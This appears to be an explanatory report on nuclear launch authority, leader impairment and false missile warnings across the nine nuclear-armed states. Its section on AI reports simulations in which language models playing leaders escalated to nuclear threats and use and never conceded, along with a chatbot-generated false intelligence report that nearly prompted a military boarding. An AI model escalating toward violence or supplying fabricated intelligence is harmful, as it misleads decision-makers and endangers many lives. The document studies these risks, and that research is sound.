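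A genuine order from the president is an extreme case of a common cause, because it reaches all the crews at once and they have trained to carry it out. Suppose a president has a 0.1 percent chance per year of giving a disastrous order, and each of two officers would obey it 99 percent of the time. The chance of a launch is then 0.098 percent per year, almost the same as without the officers. A second person at the top who wrongly agreed one time in ten would reduce it to 0.01 percent.

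With this president and 100 commanders who can act alone, the country's total risk is about 1.1 percent a year. A two-person rule for the commanders cuts that to between 0.10 and 0.11 percent, depending on how often a common cause misleads both officers. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the president, so more keys or locks further down the chain of command would barely change it. The real American system may look much like this, since Knight-Boyle considers the chance of a launch without a presidential order extremely low.

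### Always and never

Each additional person who must consent can also block a launch that the government wants. If each person needed has a 5 percent chance of being dead, out of contact or unwilling, a launch that needs four people fails 19 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for a launch that needs one. The political scientist Peter Feaver named this conflict the always/never dilemma, because nuclear weapons should always work when the proper authority orders their use and never work otherwise.

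Sole authority makes the "always" half harder, because an enemy might prevent any retaliation by killing one leader or cutting that leader's communications, which strategists call decapitation. The United States guards against this partly with aircraft that can take over from the command centres on the ground, and it always keeps one ready to take off within minutes. Pre-delegation is a cheaper protection that gives commanders permission in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. It keeps retaliation possible after the leader's death, but it also increases the number of people who can start a nuclear war.

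A crew can have the ability to launch without having permission. Giles Arceneaux and Feaver therefore classify states by when commanders gain that ability, in a chapter of Narang and Sagan's *The Fragile Balance of Terror* (2022). Commanders have it even in peacetime under delegative control, gain it early in a crisis under conditional control, and gain it only late in a crisis under assertive control.

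Conditional control is a compromise that loosens safeguards during a crisis, when everyone has worse information than usual. An opponent who sees warheads leaving storage may conclude that an attack is coming. Generals also gain influence over nuclear decisions just as politicians are trying to calm the situation. Arceneaux and Feaver argue that these conditions make escalation more likely.

Fear of losing the leadership or the arsenal pushes states towards delegation, but China and India have both had reason to worry about a nuclear first strike and have kept tight control. Facing an enemy with stronger conventional forces seems to matter more. France during the Cold War, Pakistan and North Korea were all in that position, and all gave their commanders the ability to launch in peacetime or early in a crisis. Habit also plays a part. Britain still lets its submarine crews launch without a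 code, decades after the disappearance of the Soviet threat that the system was built for. These patterns come from a handful of secretive countries, so they can't establish what causes states to delegate.

### The other eight states

Public information about the other eight states is patchy. For Britain, France, China and Israel, the table is based mainly on what Arceneaux and Feaver reported in 2022, and arrangements may have changed since. Storing warheads apart from missiles works like a slow version of the two-person rule, because several people, often from different organisations, have to cooperate before a launch.

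| State | Who decides | Coded locks | Warheads kept apart in peacetime | Submarine crews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | President alone | Yes | Not on missiles on alert | Need a coded order |
| Russia | President; role of others unclear | Probably | Not on missiles on alert | Unclear |
| United Kingdom | Prime minister | No | No | Can launch without a code |
| France | President; duty to consult disputed | Disputed | Not on submarines | Disputed |
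| China | Chairman of the Central Military Commission | Probably | Mostly, but changing | Unclear |
| Israel | Civilian leaders | Probably | Probably, except perhaps on submarines | Unclear |
| India | Prime minister, with a civilian-led authority | Probably | Less than in the past | Probably need a code |
| Pakistan | Council under the prime minister; in practice the army | Yes, simple ones | Yes | No known nuclear patrols |
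| North Korea | Kim Jong Un, who may delegate | None known | Probably | No known nuclear patrols |

Britain relies most openly on the discipline of its crews. Each new prime minister writes a "letter of last resort", which is kept in a safe on each missile submarine and tells the commander what to do if contact with the government is lost. The crew has the weapons and the targeting information, and no coded lock prevents a launch, because the armed forces successfully resisted such locks. A submarine could therefore retaliate after London had been destroyed, but its crew could also launch without permission if enough of them agreed.

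France may give its crews similar freedom, but specialists disagree about whether the crews need a code from political leaders. Specialists also disagree about whether the president can order a launch alone or must consult senior officers.

China has traditionally been at the other extreme. A political officer oversees the stored warheads and releases them to missile units only when the top leadership orders it, and a launch is supposed to stop automatically if any step fails verification. Submarines make this harder, since a submarine meant to survive a surprise attack has to carry its warheads. It is not publicly known how China or Israel controls the weapons on its submarines. Israeli leaders decided in 1962 to separate nuclear planning from ordinary military operations, and civilians appear to have kept exclusive authority since.

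India's prime minister and its civilian-led command authority still have the final say on a launch, according to The Wire, an Indian news site. Until at least the mid-2000s, one civilian agency held the nuclear cores and another the detonators, so the armed forces could not have assembled a weapon by themselves. India now keeps more of its missiles in sealed canisters with the warhead already attached. That removes a physical barrier to unauthorized use, so India relies more on coded locks, which it is thought to have on all its weapons.

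The largest gap in public knowledge concerns Russia. Its published doctrine leaves the decision to the president, but outsiders do not know for certain whether anyone else must take part. Russia also has a system called Perimeter, designed to retaliate after an attack on the leadership. According to Lee Sangkyu, a South Korean defence researcher writing in APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, if an American strike disables the normal chain of command, Perimeter launches a special missile that sends a firing order to the surviving nuclear missiles. Lee calls this automatic, but it is unclear how much human operators decide. On his account, Perimeter allows Russia to retaliate after losing its leadership without authorising many commanders in advance, but it relies on a machine to detect the attack on the leadership.

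### Pakistan's new chain of command

In Pakistan, the prime minister chairs the National Command Authority, the council responsible for nuclear weapons. Arceneaux and Feaver, who class the country's system as conditional, write that in practice the decision belonged to the military. In peacetime the warheads are partly disassembled and under central control. Early in a crisis, commanders can receive both the weapons and the ability to use them, and the locks probably do not require codes that only politicians hold.

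A constitutional amendment in November 2025 made Pakistan's army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, head of all the armed forces. He gained full command of the division that manages the warheads, according to Chatham House's *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025). A new commander now oversees the nuclear forces. The prime minister appoints this commander from the army's generals on Munir's recommendation, and nobody can challenge the appointment in court, The News reported. In August 2026 the National Assembly approved matching changes to the National Command Authority law, under which Munir's new post carries a seat on the council, according to Nukta.

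On paper, civilians remain at the top and the final nuclear authority has not moved, so a commentary in Asia Times calls these changes housekeeping. But the officers below the prime minister are now less independent of one another. The nuclear commander owes the job to Munir and reports through the army's chain of command, according to the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA). If Munir misjudges a crisis, a subordinate he chose is less likely to disagree than an admiral or an air marshal would have been.

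But involving more people does not always make a decision more cautious. Dawn's *One chief to rule all military services* (2025) cites a retired general's account of a meeting in 2019, after India had bombed a site at Balakot in Pakistan. The army chief advised restraint, but the head of the air force and the chairman of the joint chiefs reportedly overruled him. The debate was about a conventional response, but it illustrates that extra people reduce the risk only if the most cautious of them can block an attack. They may not reduce it if the decision goes to the majority or to whoever argues hardest.

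### North Korea's plan for an attack on Kim

North Korea's nuclear law of September 2022 gives Kim Jong Un sole authority over nuclear use. It also states, for the first time, that if an enemy attack endangers his command over the weapons, a nuclear strike "shall be launched automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance. Davenport (2022), in *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, reads this as a warning that killing Kim would not prevent nuclear retaliation. South Korea has openly planned for strikes on the North's leaders and has practised them with American forces.

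It is unclear what "automatically" means. Lee thinks reading the clause as pre-delegation may go too far, and expects North Korea to try to build something like Russia's Perimeter in the long run. The analyst Ankit Panda suggested in The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through* that North Korea might designate a senior official to authorise strikes if Kim were killed. Bunn writes that all nuclear-armed states have committed to keeping humans in control of launch decisions, which would be hard to reconcile with a fully automatic system.

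North Korea's revised constitution, which South Korea released in May 2026, makes Panda's reading more plausible. It gives Kim command of the nuclear forces and says that he "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces" to the state's nuclear command organisation, according to the translation in *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (Institute for the Study of War, 2026). The institute treats this provision as a new development, while 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) argues that it probably just makes public an arrangement that has existed for years. 38 North also describes the delegated power as a power to strike back, but the translated article doesn't limit it to retaliation. Fox News presented the automatic strike as part of the 2026 revision, although the wording it quoted is almost the same as in the 2022 law.

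Kim might not hand over this power, because his generals could then use the weapons without him. But the pressure to do so grows as he spreads his missiles over more places, because units there could lose contact with the capital in a war. Suppose he gave ten commanders the power to launch during a crisis, and each had an independent 1 percent chance of misusing it before the crisis ended. The chance of at least one wrongful launch would be nearly 10 percent, even if Kim never gave an order.

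The law's trigger is also vague. Outsiders do not know who would judge whether Kim's command was in danger, or on what evidence. In a conventional war, American or South Korean aircraft might bomb a communications centre without intending to kill Kim, and an officer who then could not reach him might conclude that he was dead.

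## When the leader is mistaken, impaired or irrational

In most nuclear-armed states, one person has the final word on a launch, so a great deal depends on that person's judgement. People who fear an "irrational" leader can have very different failings in mind, some of which involve no fault in reasoning. Decision theorists call a choice rational if it serves the chooser's aims, given what the chooser believes, so a leader can be rational in this sense and still start a nuclear war.

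### Weighing a first strike

Take a leader who is considering a nuclear first strike. If the opponent gives in, the leader gains G, and if the opponent retaliates, the leader loses L. Holding back costs D, which may be nothing in peacetime but a great deal for someone who is losing a war. If q is the leader's own estimate of the chance of retaliation, striking looks better than holding back when:

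q < (G + D) / (G + L)

Suppose victory is worth 1 and retaliation is a loss of 99. In peacetime, when holding back loses nothing (D = 0), the leader strikes only if retaliation seems less than 1 percent likely. If holding back means a defeat about half as bad as retaliation, the leader strikes if retaliation seems less than about 50 percent likely. If the leader is certain that an equally devastating attack is coming anyway, D is also 99, and fear of retaliation no longer deters the leader from striking.

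A misinformed leader gets D wrong, for example when a false warning of attack makes holding back look as bad as war. A leader who misjudges the opponent gets q wrong. In 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, though of sound mind, made this mistake when he sent nuclear missiles to Cuba, expecting John F. Kennedy to tolerate them once they were in place.

A leader who accepts national ruin has a small L. On 26 October 1962 Fidel Castro wrote to Khrushchev urging him to use nuclear weapons against the United States if it invaded Cuba. Thirty years later Castro told Robert McNamara, Kennedy's former defence secretary, that he had expected Cuba to be destroyed. The letter survives, so the evidence is unusually good. But Castro could not launch the Soviet weapons, and Khrushchev rejected the idea.

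Leaders who are ill, drunk, exhausted or terrified may weigh these things badly or not at all. Other leaders only pretend to be reckless. Their L is as large as anyone's, but they want opponents to think it is small.

Deterrence can work on a leader who misjudges an opponent, because the opponent can make its threat clearer. It does little to restrain a leader who is willing to accept ruin or is too drunk to consider the consequences.

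### Six reasons to strike first

Bunn identifies six kinds of incentive to use nuclear weapons first. None requires madness, and he writes that leaders or planners have considered actions of each kind.

| Incentive | What the leader believes | Effect on the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Preemptive | An attack is about to come | D rises towards L |
| Preventive | The opponent is acquiring dangerous capabilities | D rises, but the cost lies in the future |
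| Defensive | Only nuclear use can save the state, the regime or another vital interest, such as an ally | D is large |
| Offensive | Nuclear use will secure a very important victory | G is large |
| Coercive | The opponent will give in to a demand | q is small |
| Force-protective | The weapons will be lost unless they are used now | D includes the lost arsenal |

During the Berlin crisis of 1961, advisers briefed Kennedy on a nuclear first strike. According to Bunn, Kennedy ordered an option meant to coerce by deliberately and visibly raising the risk of nuclear war. In 2022 American agencies estimated a 50 percent chance that Putin would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. One can take that estimate seriously without believing Putin is irrational, because the motive it describes is defensive.

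The incentives to preempt and to protect one's forces spread from one side to the other, because one side's precautions can look like preparations for an attack and raise the other side's D. Pretending to be mad is therefore risky for a leader, since an opponent who believes the act has more reason to strike first.

### Nixon's pretence

In October 1969, Richard Nixon secretly raised the readiness of American nuclear forces for more than two weeks, in ways that Soviet intelligence would notice. Towards the end, bombers carrying nuclear weapons flew patrols in the far north. Nixon wanted Moscow to fear that he might do something drastic unless it pressed North Vietnam to make peace. Even the generals who carried out the alert did not know its purpose.

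Declassified records show that the alert took place. The phrase "madman theory" rests on weaker evidence, the 1978 memoir of Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, who recalled Nixon explaining the idea to him. The alert seems to have failed as a bluff, because the Soviet Union did not visibly change its policy on Vietnam. The episode is good evidence that a president will deliberately manipulate nuclear risk, though it is no evidence that Nixon was insane.

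Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that artificial intelligence could make nuclear threats more effective. A government might use it to take away some of its leader's power to back down, which would make the leader's threats easier to believe but would also make a mistake harder to stop.

### How often leaders are impaired

The psychiatrists Jonathan Davidson, Kathryn Connor and Marvin Swartz (2006) reviewed biographies of the 37 American presidents up to 1974 and judged that 18 had shown signs of a psychiatric disorder at some point in their lives, most often depression. In ten cases, or 27 percent, the disorder was evident in office, and in most of those it probably made the president worse at the job. Diagnoses of dead people from biographies are doubtful, and several of these men governed before nuclear weapons existed. Still, if the same rate applied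 independently to the leaders of nine states, there would be a 94 percent chance that at least one had such a disorder while in office.

Physical illness matters too. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, spent his last months in hospital with failing kidneys, from the autumn of 1983 until his death in February 1984. Relations with Washington during those months were about as bad as at any time since the Cuban missile crisis.

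Stories about Nixon's drinking vary in reliability. A biography published in 2000, relying on a CIA official's reported recollection, says that Nixon got drunk after North Korea shot down an American spy plane in April 1969 and ordered a nuclear strike. His national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, is said to have asked the Joint Chiefs to do nothing until Nixon was sober. Declassified papers confirm that the Pentagon drew up nuclear options against North Korea that year, but not that Nixon ordered a strike. The evidence is much better for 11 October 1973, during a war between Israel and its neighbours. The British prime minister wanted to speak to Nixon, and Kissinger told his deputy, in a call that his office transcribed, that the president had been "loaded" when they last talked. Two weeks later, Nixon's advisers put American forces worldwide on higher alert while he was apparently asleep.

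Impaired leaders are dangerous mainly when they have to make a nuclear decision while impaired. As an invented example, suppose a leader is unfit to decide on one day in 20 and faces such a decision once in 20 years. If the two are unrelated, an unfit leader would face the decision on average once in 400 years in one state, and once in about 44 years across nine states. But crises bring fear, lost sleep and sometimes drinking. If a crisis makes a leader three times as likely to be unfit, that becomes once in about 15 years across the nine states. Most unfit leaders would presumably still decide against a launch.

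*Psychology and the Fragility of Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), a preprint, generalizes this reasoning in a model where stress, bias and sensitivity to loss increase a leader's errors and more time to decide reduces them. In the model, deterrence fails once the errors pass a threshold. Nobody has measured that threshold, so the model can explain why short decision times are dangerous but can't be used to estimate how dangerous they are. Rose McDermott, a political scientist, argues in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* that personalist and autocratic leaders already pose a heightened risk, and that new weapons and tighter deadlines make it worse.

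### Officials who feared their president

In August 1974, as Watergate was forcing Nixon from office, Defence Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told the chairman of the Joint Chiefs that commanders should check with him or Kissinger before acting on unusual orders from the White House. Newspapers carried the story within weeks, and Schlesinger later broadly confirmed it. But no written instruction has been found, and accounts differ on whether he mentioned nuclear weapons. Schlesinger had no legal power to require a second person's consent to a presidential launch order. Nixon gave no such order, so it is unknown whether commanders would have checked first.

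A year earlier Major Harold Hering, an Air Force officer training to launch nuclear missiles, had asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him, reasoning that a launch officer didn't need to know. His question had no good answer, since a crew in a bunker can check only that an order is genuine. His discharge also suggests that the officers who end up with launch duty are those least inclined to ask such questions.

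General Mark Milley's case is the best documented. Deccan Herald's *Nuclear war could end the world* recalls that before Trump left office in January 2021, Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, openly asked Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to limit the president's ability to launch nuclear weapons. They spoke on 8 January, two days after the attack on the Capitol. Milley later testified that he explained to her how a launch order works and said he was not qualified to judge the president's mental health. The same day, he went over the launch procedures with senior officers. Bob Woodward and Robert Costa wrote in *Peril* (2021) that he made each officer confirm that Milley would be involved. Milley described this as a reminder of existing rules, but critics thought he had inserted himself between the president and the weapons. There is no public evidence that Trump was considering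 a nuclear attack.

Schlesinger and Milley both took precautions against an order that never came, so their cases don't show how often officials would refuse a real one. Both also had days to prepare, and neither faced a warning of incoming missiles.

### Would people approve a strike?

Experiments can test how people respond to a hypothetical nuclear choice. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) asked 2,957 American adults to imagine a ground war with Iran that the United States was sure to win. Respondents could continue the war or end it with a nuclear strike on a city. Half read that the strike would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and the other half read that it would kill 2 million. The number of American troops who would die if the war continued also varied between groups.

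When the text did not mention troop deaths, 13.8 percent chose the strike that would kill 100,000 Iranians. With 40,000 American lives at stake, 50 percent did. For the strike that would kill 2 million, support rose from 14.8 to 35.9 percent. Below 8,000 troop deaths, support differed little whether the strike would kill 100,000 or 2 million Iranians. Psychologists use the term "psychic numbing" for this dulling of feeling as numbers grow.

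The researchers then offered everyone both strikes alongside the ground war. Among people who had first seen only the deadlier strike, total support for nuclear use rose from 27.6 to 40 percent, mostly for the smaller strike, which one respondent called "kind of like a bargain". Among people who had first seen the smaller strike, the total barely changed, from 31.6 to 32.2 percent. Although both groups ended up with the same three options, their support differed by almost eight points, apparently because of what they had seen first. This is troubling because, under the American launch procedure, officers present a president with a prepared list of strikes.

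The researchers also scored respondents on eight attitudes related to punishment, such as support for the death penalty. The most punitive were almost five times as likely as the least punitive to choose a nuclear strike.

These results are solid evidence that many Americans do not treat nuclear use as unthinkable. They are much weaker evidence about a war between nuclear-armed states, because Iran could not strike back with nuclear weapons and the paid volunteers' answers had no real consequences. Officials also seem more cautious than the public. The political scientist Reid Pauly (2018) studied declassified records of war games that American officials and officers played during the Cold War, and found them reluctant to use nuclear weapons even in simulation. Harrington and Downer doubt that cognitive psychology is much use to nuclear strategy. Economists can check a supposed bias against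 millions of purchases, but nuclear strategists have few real decisions to check one against, since only one government has ever ordered a nuclear attack in war.

### Eight decades without an order

No leader has ordered nuclear use since 1945, although some have been ill, drunk or losing a war. The Vietnam War killed about 58,000 Americans, more than the 40,000 at which half the survey's respondents chose the smaller strike, and the United States lost it without using a nuclear weapon. North Vietnam had nuclear-armed backers, unlike the Iran of the survey, but a nuclear-armed state in a serious war normally faces an opponent with such backers. This record is good evidence that impairment and anger do not usually lead to a launch order.

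We can learn much less from the record since 1945 about the rare occasions when a badly impaired or reckless leader faces a severe nuclear crisis. Suppose there have been five. If each had a 50 percent chance of producing a launch order, the probability of seeing no such orders would be 3 percent. If each had a 10 percent chance, it would be 59 percent. So the record is evidence against the idea that such leaders nearly always launch, but it is quite compatible with a risk that nobody would knowingly accept.

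Officials in Nazi Germany quietly disobeyed a leader who had accepted national ruin. In March 1945 Hitler ordered the destruction of the country's own bridges, factories and railways. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, worked to obstruct the order, and although he later exaggerated his part, much of the destruction never happened. Officials had many chances to stall because destroying a country's infrastructure takes thousands of people and many days, whereas a missile launch would give them very few.

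Officials are sometimes less cautious than the leader. In December 1950 General Douglas MacArthur asked for discretion to use atomic weapons in the Korean War, and President Truman did not grant it.

### What leaders hear from AI systems

Even a clear-headed leader depends on what advisers report, and advisers now get some of their information from artificial intelligence. In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military made plans to intercept the ship, according to Lillis and Cohen (2026) of CNN, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, citing the same investigation, reports that armed personnel were preparing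 to board and aircraft were already in the air. It then emerged that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, writes that an analyst at Special Operations Command used a language model to generate the false report, while The Jerusalem Post reports that the analyst discovered AI had produced it. One of CNN's anonymous sources said the report "almost started a war". That may be too strong, since China might have answered a boarding with a protest, and nobody has suggested that either side prepared nuclear weapons. But the report was a common cause of error, because it misled many people at once.

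Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that present systems are dangerous enough because they can flood leaders with information and speed up a crisis. Even accurate information can mislead. In one of their examples, an AI system correctly detects mobile missile launchers on the move, and a worried official takes this as preparation for an attack, when the launchers might only be moving to avoid one. Slovic and Lin also note that respondents in the Iran survey had exact casualty figures and still responded weakly to them, so better data alone would not have corrected their judgement. That survey did not involve AI, however, and how much AI adds to ordinary human error is disputed. One worry is that developers have mostly peacetime data to train on because crises are rare. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*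 (2025) treats this as a key obstacle to making AI safe for nuclear decision-making.

Two recent studies tested what language models do when given nuclear decisions. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's move, then announced an intention and chose an action from a list ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announced intention. Both sides moved at the same time.

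In 95 percent of the games, both sides made nuclear threats or put forces on alert. A commentary, AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), described this as models reaching for the nuclear trigger 95 percent of the time, but the figure measures threats and alerts, not launches. Counting the two sides of each game separately, the models used at least battlefield nuclear weapons in about three-quarters of cases. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two cases came from a rule that occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to imitate accidents. A critic on the forum LessWrong objected in *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* that these accidents could escalate a crisis but never calm it, and happened only after a game had reached the nuclear level.

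No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne accepts that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with single multiple-choice questions instead of games. It used 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, varied the country making the decision, and asked every question five times. In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. They chose nuclear use in under 2 percent of answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. They chose nuclear threats much more often, in 8 to 22 percent of answers depending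 on the model. On average, the models chose nuclear threats or use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States.

Both studies tested GPT-5.2, and their results differed sharply. Part of the difference arises because a game gives a model many chances to use a weapon. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, and a 2 percent chance of use on each turn would give a 28 percent chance over a whole game. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 64 percent of its games, so the set-up must have mattered as well.

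This is one reason to be careful about applying either result to human leaders. A model does not fear death or have a country to lose. All of Payne's games also ended with a winner, but a real nuclear war might not. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers for comparison. Payne mentions an earlier study of a simulated crisis between the United States and China, which found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts. If so, the models are poor stand-ins for the people who would decide. Cerf (2023), a neuroscientist who analysed how senior leaders decide in war games involving weapons of mass destruction, thought humans were still more likely than machines to start a nuclear war.

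The studies are more useful as a test of AI advice. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, as having said in some form that humans will keep control of nuclear decisions. That promise does not cover the analysis a leader reads before deciding, and AI analysis may change from one run to the next. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43 percent of the escalation questions. DeepSeek-V3.2, the least consistent model, gave a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others on 42 percent of these questions, an inconsistency that an official who asked only once would not see.

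## False warnings of attack

A leader who is certain that a devastating attack is on its way has little to lose by launching. That certainty would usually begin with a warning from a satellite or radar, and both often give false warnings. Duty officers dismiss nearly all of these within minutes, so a mistaken launch is possible only if they fail to dismiss one.

### From a sensor to the president

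The United States watches for missile attacks with satellites, which detect heat, and ground radars, which track the missile itself. A reflection that causes a false alarm in one is therefore unlikely to cause one in the other. All the data go to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that judges whether an attack is real. During the Cold War, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, received some of the data directly and the rest through NORAD.

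*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) describes three conference calls that can take place between a sensor's report and a decision to launch. A report from one type of sensor leads to a missile display conference, in which duty officers try to find out what caused it. If a second type of sensor confirms the report, they call a threat assessment conference, which includes people as senior as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and starts precautions such as getting airborne command posts off the ground. If NORAD then has high confidence that the attack is real, the president joins a missile attack conference and decides whether to launch.

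In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 3,850 missile display conferences in the 18 months to June 1980, all but 147 of them routine. Four threat assessment conferences were held in the same period, and no missile attack conference had ever been held.

In practice, three of the four threat assessment conferences began without the confirmation from a second type of sensor that this scheme called for. On 3 October 1979, a single radar on the west coast indicated with "high confidence" that a submarine's missile was about to land off Oregon. The radar had detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit. William Odom, the military aide to President Carter's national security adviser, joined the call at four in the morning. Later that day, Odom (1979) wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that he had wondered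 how to use the four or five minutes left. He could have connected the president at once, but the data were too uncertain for a confident decision.

The fourth conference, in March 1980, concerned real missiles that Soviet forces had launched from the Kuril Islands in training. The possible path of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The call ended after five minutes, when it was clear that the missiles had landed in Soviet territory, according to Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980).

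### Minutes to decide

A government that wants to launch before incoming warheads land has to choose how much evidence to wait for. Barrett and colleagues define launch on warning as requiring a report from one type of sensor, either satellites or radars, and launch under attack as requiring both. Waiting for both rules out more false alarms but leaves leaders less time. Barrett and colleagues assume that the United States and Russia wait for both in calm periods and act on one in a crisis. Neither government has made its real practice clear, perhaps to complicate an attacker's plans.

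The table gives their assumptions about decision time, which is the number of minutes between sufficient evidence and the last moment at which an order could still produce a coordinated counterattack. Each entry gives the most likely value, followed by the range in brackets.

| Country warned | Apparent attack | Launch under attack | Launch on warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Land-based missiles | 15 (8–22.5) | 20 (15–25.5) |
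| United States | Submarine missiles | 0 (0–2.5) | 3 (0–5.5) |
| Russia | Land-based missiles | 11 (2–20) | 16 (9–23) |
| Russia | Submarine missiles | 0 (0–1) | 0 (0–1) |

At best, leaders might have nearly half an hour to decide how to respond to a warning. They may have no time at all if the missiles seem to come from a submarine close to the coast.

In the model, the chance that officers have not yet explained a false alarm after w minutes is exp(−w/y), where y is the average time they need, most likely about 3.5 minutes. About 40 percent of false alarms would remain unexplained after three and a quarter minutes, but only 0.3 percent after 20 minutes. A false report of a submarine attack leaves officers less time than a false report of missiles from the other side of the world, so it is far more dangerous even if the sensor error behind it is no worse.

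### How likely is a warning to be real?

Suppose that a country has one serious false alarm a year, that the yearly chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000, and that its sensors never miss an attack. One false alarm a year is close to the American record, which had six threat assessment conferences in the seven years from 1977 to 1983. Over 1,000 years there would be about 1,000 false warnings and one real one, so any given warning would have about a 0.1 percent chance of being real. In general, if a is the expected number of real attacks in some period and f is the expected number of false alarms in the same period, the chance that a warning is real is:

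a / (a + f)

If a crisis raises the yearly chance of attack to 10 percent, the chance that a warning is real rises to 0.1/1.1, or about 9 percent. That is about 90 times as high as before, with the same sensors. A leader who launched on every such warning would still start ten wars by mistake for each real attack answered.

Most crises last weeks rather than a year, which makes the problem worse. If the whole 10 percent chance of attack falls within one month, the expected number of false alarms in that month is only one-twelfth, and a warning has a 55 percent chance of being real. But the 10 percent is a guess by frightened people. If the true chance of attack that month were 1 percent, the warning would have only an 11 percent chance of being real, and a leader who believed the higher figure could not discover the mistake in time.

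A second type of sensor makes it much easier to tell real attacks from false alarms. Suppose it confirms 99 percent of real attacks and 1 percent of false alarms. If a warning is 9 percent likely to be real, confirmation raises the chance to 91 percent, and a lack of confirmation lowers it to 0.1 percent. A government needs this check most in a crisis, and gives it up if it switches to launch on warning then.

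The American procedure had a similar flaw, according to Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer whom Barrett and colleagues quote. NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about the enemy's intentions, and positive reports from any two justified high confidence that an attack was under way. In a crisis the intelligence would already be positive, so a false report from one faulty sensor could be enough. NORAD was also prepared to count a sensor that stopped working as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have disabled it.

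### A bear at Duluth, 1962

The first of the well-known false alarms came on the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, when a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure climbing the fence. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off a different alarm, the signal for fighters armed with nuclear missiles to take off. The pilots had reason to think war had begun, because their commanders had ruled out practice alerts during the crisis.

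Scott Sagan describes the incident in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The intruder was a bear. After Duluth reported that there was no sabotage, an officer at Volk Field drove onto the runway and flashed his lights to stop the aircraft. The fighters' weapons were for shooting down bombers over North America, so this was not the start of an attack on the Soviet Union. The more likely danger was an accident, or a nuclear shot at one of the many American bombers in the air that week.

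### A test and a faulty chip, 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet missile attack. In a report to President Carter, attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Defence Secretary Harold Brown explained that a test scenario had entered the live warning display. Within a minute, officers who received sensor data directly saw that something was wrong. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, but the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected none. Brown wrote that it took less than six minutes to establish that the attack was not real. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time as eight minutes.

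Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without him on board. Brown assured Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated, but Wright (2015) writes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that bomber crews went to their planes. Brown's report is closer to the event, but he had a motive to play the incident down.

Newspapers reported that an operator had caused the false warning by mistakenly loading a training tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because the simulated attack came from software for testing NORAD's computers and nobody knows how it reached the live display. Engineers could not reproduce the failure, and NORAD's commander, Hartinger, left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

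The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". American officials sent a reply that one State Department adviser thought insulting. Brezhnev's concern was reasonable, because the precautions one country takes after a false alarm can cause a false alarm in another.

Seven months later, a 46-cent chip caused another false alarm. To check that its lines were open, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts test messages formatted like real attack warnings, with zeros for the number of missiles. In the early hours of 3 June 1980, the chip began to replace some of the zeros with twos. A screen at Strategic Air Command showed 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200. A duty officer, under instructions to act on any sign of attack, sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. NORAD's sensors showed no attack, but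 its staff could not see what their equipment was sending out.

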